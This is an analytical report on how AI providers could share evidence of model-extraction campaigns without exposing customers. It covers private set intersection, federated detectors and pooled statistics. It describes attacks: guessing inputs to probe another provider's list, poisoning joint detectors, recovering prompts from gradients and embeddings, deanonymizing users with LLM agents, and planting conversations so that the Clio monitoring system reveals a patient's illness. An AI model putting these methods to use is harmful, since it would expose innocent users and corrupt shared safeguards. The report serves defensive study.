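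Attached scores can reveal more in a single run. Falzon and Tang (2025), in *Learning from Functionality Outputs*, studied a version of Private Join and Compute that multiplies the two companies' numbers for each shared customer and adds up the results. Suppose B guesses three customers and gives them the numbers 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and A's risk scores run from 0 to 100. If the total is 4,070,000, B can tell that the third customer's score is 4 and the second's is 70. The first customer either has a score of zero or isn't on A's list.

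Adding random noise to the answer gives limited protection. In one test, Falzon and Tang hid ten values among 1,000 candidates and added a little noise to each total. An attacker still recovered all ten exactly in 133 runs. More noise would give better protection but make the result less useful. After hearing about the attacks, the maintainers of Google's code added a warning about running the protocol many times on the same or similar lists.

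Signed entries offer stronger protection. In authorised PSI, a trusted third party, called a judge, signs each identifier before the comparison, and unsigned identifiers can't produce a match. A payment processor could act as the judge for cards, signing only those that a provider had charged. B could then no longer enter the cards of people who had never paid it.

The judge would normally see everything that a provider submits, which creates a new privacy problem. Falzon and Markatou (2025), in *Re-visiting Authorized Private Set Intersection*, therefore let a provider show the judge only part of its list. Their protocol sends a lot of data, and Koster, Falzon and Markatou (2025), in *Bandwidth Efficient Partial Authorized PSI*, propose one that sends less. Because the judge checks only a sample, a provider could still include some guessed entries. It is also hard to see who could vouch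 for an IP address, since a provider can claim that a connection came from anywhere. And a signature proves only that a customer is real, so B could still enter thousands of genuine customers whom it had no reason to suspect.

A provider can also commit to its list in advance. In the protocol by Goel and colleagues, each provider publishes a 32-byte code that is calculated from its entire list but reveals none of the entries. In later comparisons, neither provider can add entries that weren't on its list when it made the code. The provider that receives the result must use its exact list, but the other can still leave entries out. For lists of about 65,000 to 17 million entries, the protocol took 1.22 to 1.98 times as long as the one it builds on and required 1.57 to 2.04 times as much data.

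If B had to commit to a list, and A refused runs that used only part of it, B couldn't narrow down its guesses by testing a new half each time. B could still include 50,000 guesses in the original list. An auditor could later demand that list and ask B to justify its entries, which might deter a company with a reputation to protect.

Rate limits are simpler. If each provider can enter only 1,000 identifiers a day, B can test at most 365,000 guesses a year with ordinary PSI. With count-only PSI and one run a day, B would need eleven days to find a single match among 1,024 guesses, and by then a reseller would probably have replaced the account. The limits would also slow honest investigations of networks with 20,000 accounts.

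Raguso and colleagues caution that attackers tend to find methods that need fewer runs, and that they can get around rate limits by pretending to be several participants. Such pretending would be hard in a group of six well-known companies, but it could become a problem if the group admitted hundreds of small developers and resellers. Requiring a minimum list size cannot replace a rate limit. Carpent, Hwang and Tsudik note in *Element Distinctness and Bounded Input Size in Private Set Intersection* that a company can reach the minimum with fake or repeated entries and still test a single name.

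### When the operator changes its details

A careful operator can defeat PSI by using different email addresses, cards and connections at each provider. The providers' lists then have no entries in common, so the protocol correctly reports no matches. Providers therefore can't treat an empty result as evidence that they face separate campaigns.

Even a little carelessness can produce a match, however. Suppose a campaign has 300 accounts at A, and each has a 1% chance of sharing a card with an account at B. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one match is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. B could then use the matched account's timing or prompts to find the rest of the group. Assuming independence probably overstates the chance of a match, because an operator that buys separate cards for each provider is likely to do so for every account.

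Matching works better on identifiers that operators change slowly, such as cards, phone numbers or the bank account behind a reseller's payments. Anthropic reported that the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, so at least one campaign reused them within a single provider. But a passport number or bank account identifies a person more directly than an IP address does, and a reseller can hide its bank account by paying with virtual cards.

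If providers match accounts on several kinds of identifier, an operator has to change all of them to avoid a match. Meta designed a protocol that compares records on details such as email address and phone number, starting with those least likely to change. *PrivacyGo* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes another protocol, developed at TikTok, that also aims to hide the number of matches because that number can leak information.

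Meta's version trades some privacy for speed. Raguso and colleagues showed that a company could choose its entries to partly reconstruct the other company's records in a single run, including which details belonged to the same person. Meta's developers acknowledged the leak and said that no production system was using the protocol. AI providers could avoid the problem by running ordinary PSI separately for cards, phone numbers and email addresses. Each company would then use its own records to connect the matches to its accounts.

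The number of shared accounts these methods would find depends on how often operators reuse their details at different companies, and no provider has published a figure for this. Two providers could estimate it by comparing the payment cards on their banned accounts, using a method that reveals only the number of matches and identifies no customers.

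## Can providers run a joint detector without pooling their records?

Providers can run a joint detector while each keeps its records on its own systems. The methods are well established, and banks have had encouraging results with them on simulated payments. However, nobody appears to have published a trial on language-model traffic. The most common method improves each provider's detector but does not show how accounts at different providers are connected.

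A joint detector would be most useful against an operator careful enough to defeat private set intersection, because providers can then compare only behaviour. They can do so by training a detector together or by computing a single statistic, such as an average, over all their traffic.

### Training a detector together

Federated learning trains one model on several organisations' data without moving the data. Taiwo, Nişan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity*, describe the standard procedure, federated averaging, which repeats four steps:

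1. A central server chooses the participants for the round.
2. It sends them the current model.
3. Each participant trains the model further on its own records.
4. The participants send back their changed models, and the server averages them into a new one.

Participants with more data get more weight in the average. Suppose a detector has one adjustable number, which sets how much round-the-clock activity raises an account's suspicion score. After local training, the number is 0.2 at Provider A, which has 600 accounts, 0.5 at B, which has 300, and 0.8 at C, which has 100. Each provider's weight is its share of the 1,000 accounts, so the new value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. A real detector has thousands or millions of such numbers, and the server averages each in the same way.

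This usually requires accounts that a provider has already labelled as innocent or part of a campaign. If A has caught operators extracting hidden reasoning and B never has, B gets a detector trained on A's cases and runs it on its own traffic. The detector might flag 40 accounts at B, but it can't show that they belong to the same operator as 60 accounts at A.

### Adding up numbers without revealing them

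Secure aggregation lets a server add up the participants' numbers without seeing any one of them. Suppose three providers, A, B and C, want to know how many accounts in total match a suspicious pattern. A has 5, B has 8 and C has 11. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one provider adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. A and B choose 20, A and C choose 7, and B and C choose 31.

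| Provider | Its own number | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 20 + 7 | 32 |
| B | 8 | − 20 + 31 | 19 |
| C | 11 | − 7 − 31 | −27 |
| Total | 24 | 0 | 24 |

The server receives 32, 19 and −27, which add up to the correct total of 24. Real systems draw masks from a fixed range and keep only remainders, so a masked number reveals nothing about the original.

If C's connection fails before it sends its number, the other masks no longer cancel, so practical versions include a way to recover from this. Providers can also use the total to work out another's number. If A and B tell each other their numbers, they can subtract their sum, 13, from the total, 24, to learn C's. Two providers gain nothing from secure aggregation, because each could subtract its own number from the total to get the other's. With the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, five would have to work together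 to learn the sixth's number.

Masking doesn't reduce accuracy. *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications* (2020) contrasts it with adding random noise, which protects participants but makes the result somewhat less accurate. The paper demonstrates the two methods combined on real card-fraud data.

### Pooling the traffic test

Computing a shared statistic is simpler than training a model. For example, the traffic-window test checks whether a batch of queries differs from ordinary traffic. To run it jointly, each provider turns its queries into vectors with the same encoder and sends only their average and the number of queries. If one provider's average is (0.2, 0.4) over 3,000 queries and another's is (0.6, 0.0) over 1,000, the joint average is (0.3, 0.3). A provider's average would show a competitor what its customers do, but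 secure aggregation can produce the joint average without revealing either provider's.

Whether pooling helps depends on how the operator spreads the campaign. If the campaign makes up a share ρ of the n queries at one provider, it shifts the average by an amount proportional to ρ. The random variation in the average is proportional to 1/√n, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows as ρ√n.

Suppose k providers contribute n queries each, so the pool has kn queries. If the campaign has the same share ρ of every provider's queries, the ratio becomes ρ√(kn), which is √k times better than a single provider's ratio. If the campaign uses only one provider, its share of the pool falls to ρ/k. The ratio is then (ρ/k)√(kn), or ρ√n/√k, which is √k times worse than that provider would get alone.

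For example, if a campaign accounts for 5% of a provider's 1,600 queries, and its queries differ from ordinary ones by one standard deviation, the provider's ratio is 0.05 × √1,600 = 2. The table shows what happens when four providers pool their averages.

| Providers that the campaign uses | Ratio for one affected provider | Ratio for the pool of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

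If a campaign is equally strong at each provider it uses, pooling across k providers helps only when the campaign uses more than √k of them. With six providers, that means at least three. Providers should therefore keep running their own tests alongside the joint one, with slightly stricter thresholds because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

This illustrative calculation assumes that ordinary traffic is similar at every provider. But one provider may serve mostly programmers and another mostly students, and that difference could be far larger than any shift a campaign causes. Each provider could subtract its own past average before sending anything, so that the pool measures only changes. Some innocent changes, however, happen everywhere at once. At the start of a school term, homework questions increase at every provider, and pooling strengthens that false signal by the same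 factor of √k.

A plain average also misses some differences that the full test detects with its kernel. Providers could avoid this with a standard approximation that turns each query into a longer vector, whose averages still combine by weighted sum. The closest existing evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran the full test on a single pool of queries. At low shares, it detected campaigns that used a fixed template or a specialised subject more easily than campaigns built from Wikipedia text.

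If the joint test raises an alarm, the providers still don't know which of them has the campaign. But the joint average shows the direction of the shift in traffic, and each provider can search its own accounts for questions that deviate in that direction. In single-provider studies, following a lead like this was much easier than finding a campaign from scratch.

Some forms of clustering, which sorts records into groups without labelled examples, also suit this approach. *Federated Intrusion Detection System Based on Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Gourceyraud et al., 2025) presents a joint method for choosing the groups' starting points that is mathematically equivalent to choosing them with all the data in one place.

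### Trials on financial crime

In 2022 the British and American governments launched competitions for private federated learning with combined prizes of $1.6 million, according to the UK government's *UK and US launch innovation prize challenges in privacy-enhancing technologies*. In the financial-crime track, teams had to find anomalous payments in synthetic data. A messaging network held the payment data, and banks held the status of each account, such as whether it was frozen.

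Qi writes in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* that seven teams completed working systems for this track of the American competition, and four reached the final. Independent attackers then had two and a half weeks and full access to the code to test the privacy claims. All the top teams added random noise, and most also used cryptography. The winning team, from Rutgers University, reported no significant loss of accuracy compared with pooling the data.

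*A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* (Zhang, Drew and colleagues, 2023) reports the third-placed team's results. The team used a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding rare crimes without many false alarms. Its system scored 0.684, compared with 0.704 for pooled data. In a separate test that divided the accounts among 50 or more banks, the score fell to 0.534. Averaging the banks' models too rarely seems to have caused this drop, since with 100 banks the score was 0.534 after five rounds of averaging and 0.704 after ten.

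The competition's task resembles the problem an aggregator and a model's host would face, because the aggregator knows the customer and the host holds the prompt. But the two companies would first have to match their records of each request. Two developers would have the same kinds of records about different requests, which suits ordinary federated averaging better.

Project Aurora compared federated learning with pooling in more detail. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, using 29 financial institutions in six countries. It then added laundering schemes that passed money through layers of accounts. BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023) reports these approximate results:

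| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Each institution alone, with fixed rules | up to 25% | baseline |
| One pool per country | 60% | nearly 80% |
| One pool per country, with federated learning between countries | 70% | over 75% |
| Federated learning between all institutions | slightly under 70% | 40% |
| One international pool | 75% | 80% |

The table exaggerates the benefit of cooperation because the institutions working alone used fixed rules, while every other arrangement used machine learning. In another part of the project, BIS tested machine learning at single institutions without any sharing. The models found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did, and the best one cut false positives by 40%. Federated learning between all institutions therefore shows no clear advantage in false positives over machine learning at each institution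 alone.

The gain in launderers found is also uncertain. Elsewhere, BIS says full federation found twice as many as the rules did, which would be at most about 50% of launderers rather than nearly 70%. If that is right, federation added nothing to what single institutions achieved with machine learning.

Full federation improved detection inside each institution but missed connections between launderers at different ones, because each institution still analysed only its own payments. AI providers also lack information about such connections. BIS also tried to analyse all the data in encrypted form, but the encrypted files were too large to process, even with 70 gigabytes of memory. According to BIS's web page *Project Aurora*, a second phase is to include real-world tests. That phase was still under way in July 2025.

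Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, divided a synthetic payment network into 4 to 32 parts and trained detectors by federated averaging. F1 scores fell towards zero as the number of parts grew if the detectors ignored payments between parts, but held up if each part used its own records of those payments. In the second case, one type of detector's score fell by only 0.008 between 4 parts and 32.

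AI providers can't copy this solution. Both banks record a payment between them, but OpenAI has no record of a prompt sent to Claude. Two companies have records of the same request only when a customer uses a developer's model through an aggregator or cloud platform.

Losavio and colleagues also let the parts share either simple transaction counts or detailed descriptions that a model had learned for each account. In controlled tests, the counts kept most of their benefit even with enough noise for strong privacy protection, but the learned descriptions lost theirs before the noise gave meaningful protection. AI providers might likewise do better to share a few simple counts, such as the number of new accounts using a certain template, than anything more complex.

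Federated training has looked better when each participant knows a different kind of fraud. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.643 for simulated institutions training alone, 0.903 for federated training and 0.925 for pooled data. Federated training achieved about 92% of the gain from pooling. AI providers that have each caught a different type of campaign could plausibly benefit in a similar way.

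The payment network Swift (2025) tested a federated fraud detection model with 13 financial institutions, using ten million artificial transactions. Swift says the model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. It planned to use real transactions in a second phase.

### When the participants' data differ

Studies of computer intrusions show that federated averaging can perform poorly when participants have different data. Taiwo and colleagues divided malware samples among 50 simulated participants and found that accuracy and stability fell as the mix of malware became more uneven. In the most uneven version, most participants had samples from only one or two malware families. Training rounds went better when the selected participants covered a wider range of families between them.

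*FedLiTeCAN* (2025), a study of attacks on in-car networks, reports a performance drop of about 6.5% with four participants and 9.6% with six. In *Sentinel* (2025), which covers networks of connected devices, standard averaging improved slowly and erratically on uneven data. Sentinel's own method was much steadier. On one difficult dataset, its F1 score varied by about 5 percentage points, while the scores of two other methods varied by roughly 24 to 26 points.

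A joint detector can work on real records despite this difficulty. *Entente* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided three large sets of real network logs among simulated participants and tested a system that adjusts each participant's influence in every round. On one dataset, the system beat a detector trained on all the data together by more than 0.1 in average precision. On another, one of the two types of detector tested did poorly with every federated method, because the logs contained only a few hundred attack events. AI providers would also have few confirmed campaigns to learn from.

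Providers may also record the same thing in different ways. One might count a long conversation as a single request and another as fifty. Analysts would normally notice this by comparing the records, but here they aren't allowed to. *Scalability Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, calls aligning such definitions the biggest obstacle to data quality. Providers could agree on definitions beforehand and test them on invented accounts.

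### Updates that reveal training data

The models that participants send back can reveal their training data. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack called gradient inversion, in which the attacker guesses the training data, calculates how that guess would have changed the model, and keeps adjusting the guess until the calculated change closely matches the real one. If providers trained a detector directly on prompts, the attacker might recover parts of a customer's conversation.

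Secure aggregation makes this harder because the server can read only the combined change. Training on many accounts at once also helps, since each account then has less effect on the result. But the finished detector can still reveal something about its training data, such as whether it included a particular account. The top teams in the American competition added noise partly for this reason. Providers could reduce the risk further by training only on figures such as request rates and account ages, which contain no user text. The detector would then miss campaigns that stand out only by their prompts.

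### False contributions

A dishonest participant can also sabotage the joint detector, an attack researchers call poisoning. A provider that earns a lot from resellers could label their accounts as innocent and so train everyone's detector to ignore them. It could also label innocent accounts as guilty to make its rivals' detectors flag good customers.

Because the server takes an average, one extreme contribution can outweigh many honest ones. If five providers send a value of 0.4 and a sixth sends 10, the equally weighted average is 2. Xu and colleagues limit the size of each participant's changes, which kept the attack's success rate below 10% in one of their tests. Without the limit, attacks succeeded more often, and very large changes could stop the training from finishing. A limit doesn't stop a participant from making small, harmful changes in every round.

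A campaign operator can poison the detector without help from any provider, because its queries can get mixed into the examples of ordinary traffic. The same can happen with a single provider's tests, but joint training would spread the resulting error to every participant.

Defences against leaks conflict with defences against poisoning. The server has to see a contribution to limit its size, but secure aggregation hides each contribution. In the example with masks, C could have claimed 1,011 accounts instead of 11, and the server could not have told who inflated the total.

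Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this by letting C prove that its hidden number is below a limit without revealing it. These proofs take extra computing power and can't show that the number is true. The server could also combine the six providers' numbers in two groups of three and compare the totals, although smaller groups hide each member less well. More simply, every provider could test a new joint detector on its own known cases before using it.

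### Who benefits?

Small providers would probably benefit more than large ones. A small company with few confirmed campaigns could gain a detector it could not train alone. The largest companies would supply most of the examples, which would improve their competitors' defences, and might learn little in return. They might still join if they expect to face campaigns that other providers have already caught.

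Weighting by size creates a problem for small providers as well. If a provider has 2% of the pooled traffic and a campaign makes up 5% of its queries, those queries are only 0.1% of the pool and will probably be indistinguishable from noise. Giving every provider equal weight would help, but averages from small providers are noisier, so the joint result would be less precise.

*Federated Naive Bayes with Real Mixture of Gaussians and Institutional Governance Regularization* (Herrera Logroño, 2026) weights each institution partly by how well it does in risk-management audits. This did better than weighting by size on all three intrusion datasets tested. Competing AI companies might find it hard to agree on an auditor, and a company that does well in an audit may still lack useful examples of extraction.

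### Secure hardware or a trusted third party

Providers could avoid several of these problems by putting their records in one protected place. Secure hardware, also called confidential computing, runs a program in a part of a computer's memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read. The chip produces a signed statement of which program is running. Each provider can check this statement before sending its encrypted records, and the program can return only the results they have all agreed to.

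A program running in hardware-protected memory could search all the providers' accounts for the same prompt template or rhythm, which federated training can't do. It could also check every contribution without showing the data to a person. Google Cloud says its work with Swift combines this kind of hardware with federated learning. But providers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from supposedly protected memory. The records would also leave the provider, so its lawyers might still regard this as disclosure.

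With a trusted third party, the providers rely on an organisation rather than a chip. Its analysts could examine a suspicious group, ask a provider for an explanation, and correct records that didn't match. Project Aurora suggests that pooling helps, since its international pool found the most launderers and the most connections between them. However, BIS warns that a large data pool could become a "honeypot" for criminals, hostile governments and dishonest insiders. A pool of AI conversations would be an even more attractive target than a pool of payment records.

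The table compares the options. Its entries follow from how each one works.

| Option | What leaves the provider | Can it connect accounts at different providers? | Can anyone check a contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated training with secure aggregation | Masked changes to a model | No | Only its size, with extra proofs |
| Shared statistic with secure aggregation | Masked totals | Indirectly, if each provider searches for the same pattern | Only its size, with extra proofs |
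| Secure hardware | Encrypted records | Yes | Yes, automatically |
| Trusted third party | Records that its analysts can use | Yes | Yes, including by hand |

Sometimes a third party already holds some of the combined records. A payment system processes transactions for many banks, and BIS's *Project Hertha* tested how much analysis of such a system's data could add to what banks find on their own. The nearest equivalents for AI are payment processors, which may handle the same card for several providers, and aggregators, which pass one customer's requests to many models. Both could look for campaigns in the records they already hold, without any provider sending them more. Processors would miss customers who paid in other ways, and aggregators would miss those who went directly to a developer.

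## Could shared signals identify innocent users?

Shared signals could identify innocent users even if providers first removed every name and email address. A few unusual details can single out one person's record, and language models have made it easier to connect that record to a name. The risk is greater when providers share prompts, since a handful may be enough to reveal who wrote them, than when they share a count of suspicious accounts, which reveals very little about anyone in it.

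A journalist might investigate factory accidents in a country where Provider A doesn't sell access. She reaches A's model through a reseller, using the same accounts as an extraction campaign. She also has an account in her own name at Provider B, and connects to it through a relay server that the reseller also uses. The evidence against the campaign therefore includes traces of her activity, although she has nothing to do with it.

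### How a few details single out one record

In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings from 480,189 subscribers so that outside researchers could improve its recommendations. It removed the subscribers' names but left the films, ratings and dates. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew a little about a subscriber's viewing could usually find that person's record.

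Their program scores each record by how well it fits what the attacker knows. Each film's weight is 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The program declares a match only if the best score is well above the second-best.

An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's film ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within two weeks could single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates to within three days were enough for 68%. Without dates, an attacker who had six of eight ratings right could single out 84% of subscribers if the films were outside the 500 most popular.

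These percentages assume that the attacker already has the right information. When Narayanan and Shmatikov tried to match a few dozen users of the film site IMDb to Netflix's published records, they found two convincing matches. Netflix had published records for only about an eighth of its subscribers, so many of the other users may not have been in the data. One matched user's private Netflix ratings suggested political and religious views that his public IMDb ratings had not revealed.

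A user's prompt history can be as distinctive as a list of the films they have watched. Thousands of people might ask about boiler explosions, a particular province's labour law or Portuguese grammar, but perhaps only one person asks about all three.

Timings can also identify people. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite an earlier finding that four places and times could single out 95% of people in mobile phone records. A log of IP addresses and connection times resembles those records. *Digital Stylometry* (2016) tested whether activity times alone could match 5,612 people's accounts on different social networks. Matching by activity times worked much better than the baseline, though less well than matching by the users' language.

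If A shared the exact time of every request, B could look for customers whose activity matched those times. This would be harder if a reseller mixed several people's requests in one account. The rhythm indicator in the Grey Heron record avoids this privacy problem because it doesn't include any individual's schedule.

### Identifying people from what they write

Language models can identify people from ordinary text, without the structured data that the Netflix attack needed. Lermen and colleagues removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and gave summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. All these users had publicly linked their accounts to their professional profiles, so they were probably easier to identify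 than people who try to stay anonymous.

In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched professional profiles to forum accounts. At a threshold where 99% of the declared matches were correct, their method found 45.1% of the true matches. An adapted version of the Netflix attack found 0.1%.

Masking names in the text does not reliably prevent identification. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews about using AI at work, based on public information about real people. They then masked the named entities in a sample of interviews whose subjects AI agents could already identify. At least one agent still identified the right person in 85.3% of them. The agents also made many wrong guesses, but for the six strongest set-ups, keeping only the answers that the agents rated as high-confidence raised the share of correct ones from 18–45% to 89–97%. The subjects had all promoted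 themselves online, which again made the task easier.

Results on real chatbot logs have been more modest. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports one confirmed identification among 30 privacy-relevant ChatGPT conversations. The agent combined a rough location, an affiliation, a research topic and hints about publications, none of which identified the person alone. It then compared events in the logs with public career histories.

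*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the journalist's situation. It tests whether a provider can link prompts that a service forwards without the sender's identity to customers whose past conversations the provider already has. With the threshold set to wrongly link about 10% of people who had no known history, the provider correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of users of AI coding tools, and for up to 10% of users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

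The coding result comes from only about 30 people, who each contributed far more conversations than the WildChat users. At the WildChat rates, if 1,000 of a reseller's customers had a history at the provider and 1,000 didn't, the provider would correctly link about 100 people from the first group and wrongly link about 100 from the second. At least half its matches would be wrong, and each wrong match would attribute somebody else's prompts to an innocent customer.

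Removing personal details and rewriting prompts in a standard style barely reduced the success rate. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports better results from masking revealing context and writing a replacement, which kept 72% to 76% of the useful content. Even so, A would be unwise to send B any individual's prompts, as opposed to wording shared by many accounts.

### Recovering prompts from embeddings

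Sharing an embedding instead of a prompt can still expose the prompt, because software can often turn the embedding's list of numbers back into text. In a method called vec2text, one model guesses the text from the embedding. The program then computes the guess's embedding and compares it with the original, and a second model corrects the guess. The correction is repeated several times. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports that the best version in the original 2023 work recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

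Elaasar and Lopes tried the method on newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five corrections. The table shows how often it recovered the whole text, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Encoder | Health-related prompts | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
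| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health prompts may have been easier to recover because many started with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Longer prompts would probably be harder to recover word for word, but an attacker may need only the subject. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that recovers a text's key meaning without training a new model for each encoder.

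According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all the reconstruction attacks it surveys need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Providers that compared embeddings would share an encoder, so they would all have that access. The average embedding of thousands of prompts should be much safer to share, unless one person wrote most of them.

### Who could learn what?

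The table lists four parties that might obtain A's records of the campaign. Its entries are inferences from what each party would already know.

| Who has the records | What they could learn about the journalist | What they could combine the records with |
|---|---|---|
| Provider B, a rival | That A suspects traffic from an address she uses, and perhaps which of the reseller's prompts are hers | Her named account and past conversations at B |
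| A government | That she used a reseller, and what she is investigating | Telephone, internet and bank records |
| An insider at a provider or sharing body | Whether a particular person is under suspicion | Personal knowledge of that person |
| An outsider, after a breach | Anything in the stolen records | Leaked databases, the web and AI agents |

A government is the most dangerous of these for the journalist, because it can find out who connected to the relay server at a given time and punish her or her sources. A promise of confidentiality may not stop a court from demanding the records. Pham and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on what could happen to sensitive chats in a lawsuit: "we could be required to produce that."

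Shared signals could also expose the companies' own secrets. If A shared details of its business accounts, B's sales staff could learn which customers to approach. A dishonest participant could get similar information from private set intersection by entering guesses. An insider could also tell a campaign's operator which accounts A had flagged.

Shared records can harm people without naming them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists the privacy risks the company checks for before publishing usage data. These include revealing something sensitive about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation, and linking a company to its unannounced plans. If a shared record showed that someone in a newsroom of six was asking about a certain factory, the factory's owner might be able to work out who it was.

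### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. A calculation M satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of possible results S. The calculation has to include some randomness, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. If ε is 0.5, then e^ε is about 1.65, so adding the journalist's data can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely.

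A provider can add random noise to a count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The noise has a scale of 1/ε, which is 2 here, and falls between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time.

Suppose 120 accounts at A match a suspicious pattern, and one belongs to the journalist. The random noise is +3, so A reports 123. An observer already knows that the other 119 accounts match and thinks there is a 50% chance that hers matches too. The noise was +3 if her account matches and +4 if it doesn't. Noise of +3 is 1.65 times as likely as +4, so the observer's estimate rises only from 50% to about 62%.

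The same noise would not hide a campaign. If an operator opened 5,000 accounts that matched the pattern, the count would rise by about 5,000, and every provider that received the count would notice.

The protection weakens if A keeps reporting. After seven daily counts, each with fresh noise, ε adds up to 3.5, and the observer's estimate could reach 97% in the worst case. A would also need three times as much noise to protect someone with three accounts.

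Noise can't protect a signal meant to identify one account. Suppose A has flagged 100 of its million accounts and wants to tell B which ones. To keep ε at 0.5, A could report each account's true status 62% of the time and the opposite 38% of the time. B would then get a list of about 62 flagged accounts and 377,000 innocent ones.

A could reduce the errors to one in 10,000, but B's list would still contain about as many innocent accounts as flagged ones. ε would also have to rise to about 9.2, which offers almost no protection because a person's data could then make a result 10,000 times as likely. B can act on a named account only if the signal depends heavily on that account, which differential privacy prevents.

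### Limits on sharing and storage

When signals have to be precise, providers can limit what they share, how long they keep it and who may use it, but each limit leaves some people exposed.

A minimum group size stops a provider from publishing anything about fewer than, say, 20 accounts. But outsiders can sometimes work out a withheld small number from the published figures. In Anthropic's example, a group has 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. A group of 20 also gives little protection if all 20 share the same secret. Anthropic therefore considers how sensitive the subject is, since it is worse to be identified as one of 20 people planning to leave a partner than as one of 20 who like swimming.

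The same idea works badly on detailed records. A technique called k-anonymity blurs the details an attacker might know until each combination fits at least k people. Narayanan and Shmatikov note that it fails completely on records as detailed as film ratings, and prompts are even more detailed.

Keeping data only briefly reduces what a thief or a court can obtain later, but detectors need some history. The best detector in Khilar's October study compared each account with the previous four weeks of traffic. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Claude Fable 5 for security reasons, and business customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

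Anthropic responded with a different arrangement, which it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's software still checks for misuse. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. This protects confidential work well, but it would leave Anthropic with less evidence to compare with other providers', and the alerts would warn any customer that was itself running an extraction campaign.

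A purpose limit is a promise about how records will be used. B might agree to search the records only for extraction. That would stop its sales staff from using them, but it would not bind someone who stole them and might not stop a court from obtaining them.

Audit logs record who looked up which account and when. They discourage employees from snooping and help investigators after a leak, but somebody has to read them, and by then the employee has already seen the information. The logs are also sensitive, because they show whom a provider has been investigating.

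### Could providers share summaries of conversations?

A provider can study misuse without staff reading individual conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. A language model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its subject, and the system groups similar conversations. A model then writes a short description of each group. Clio drops groups that are too small, and another model checks the descriptions for personal information. Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated abuse and to study ordinary use.

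Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received descriptions and totals, but not the conversations. Anthropic's staff checked every description and altered or removed less than 5% in each study. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and could not.

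Some results are safe to share. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of the 250,000 conversations analyzed, or about five, broke the company's election rules. That figure contains no information about who had those conversations.

Written descriptions are riskier. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real chats. The attacker knew a few facts about a patient and planted conversations designed to make the system reveal the patient's illness. This worked in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. The highest success rate came from a version that ran on Qwen models, and the rate fell to 2% with Claude models and 100,000 conversations.

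Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know when Anthropic would sample conversations, and the planted conversations would have to survive random selection and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious operators already send conversations in enormous numbers. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude support their point about volume, though an operator would still have to get past the sampling and the reviewers. The researchers favour systems with formal guarantees, such as URANIA.

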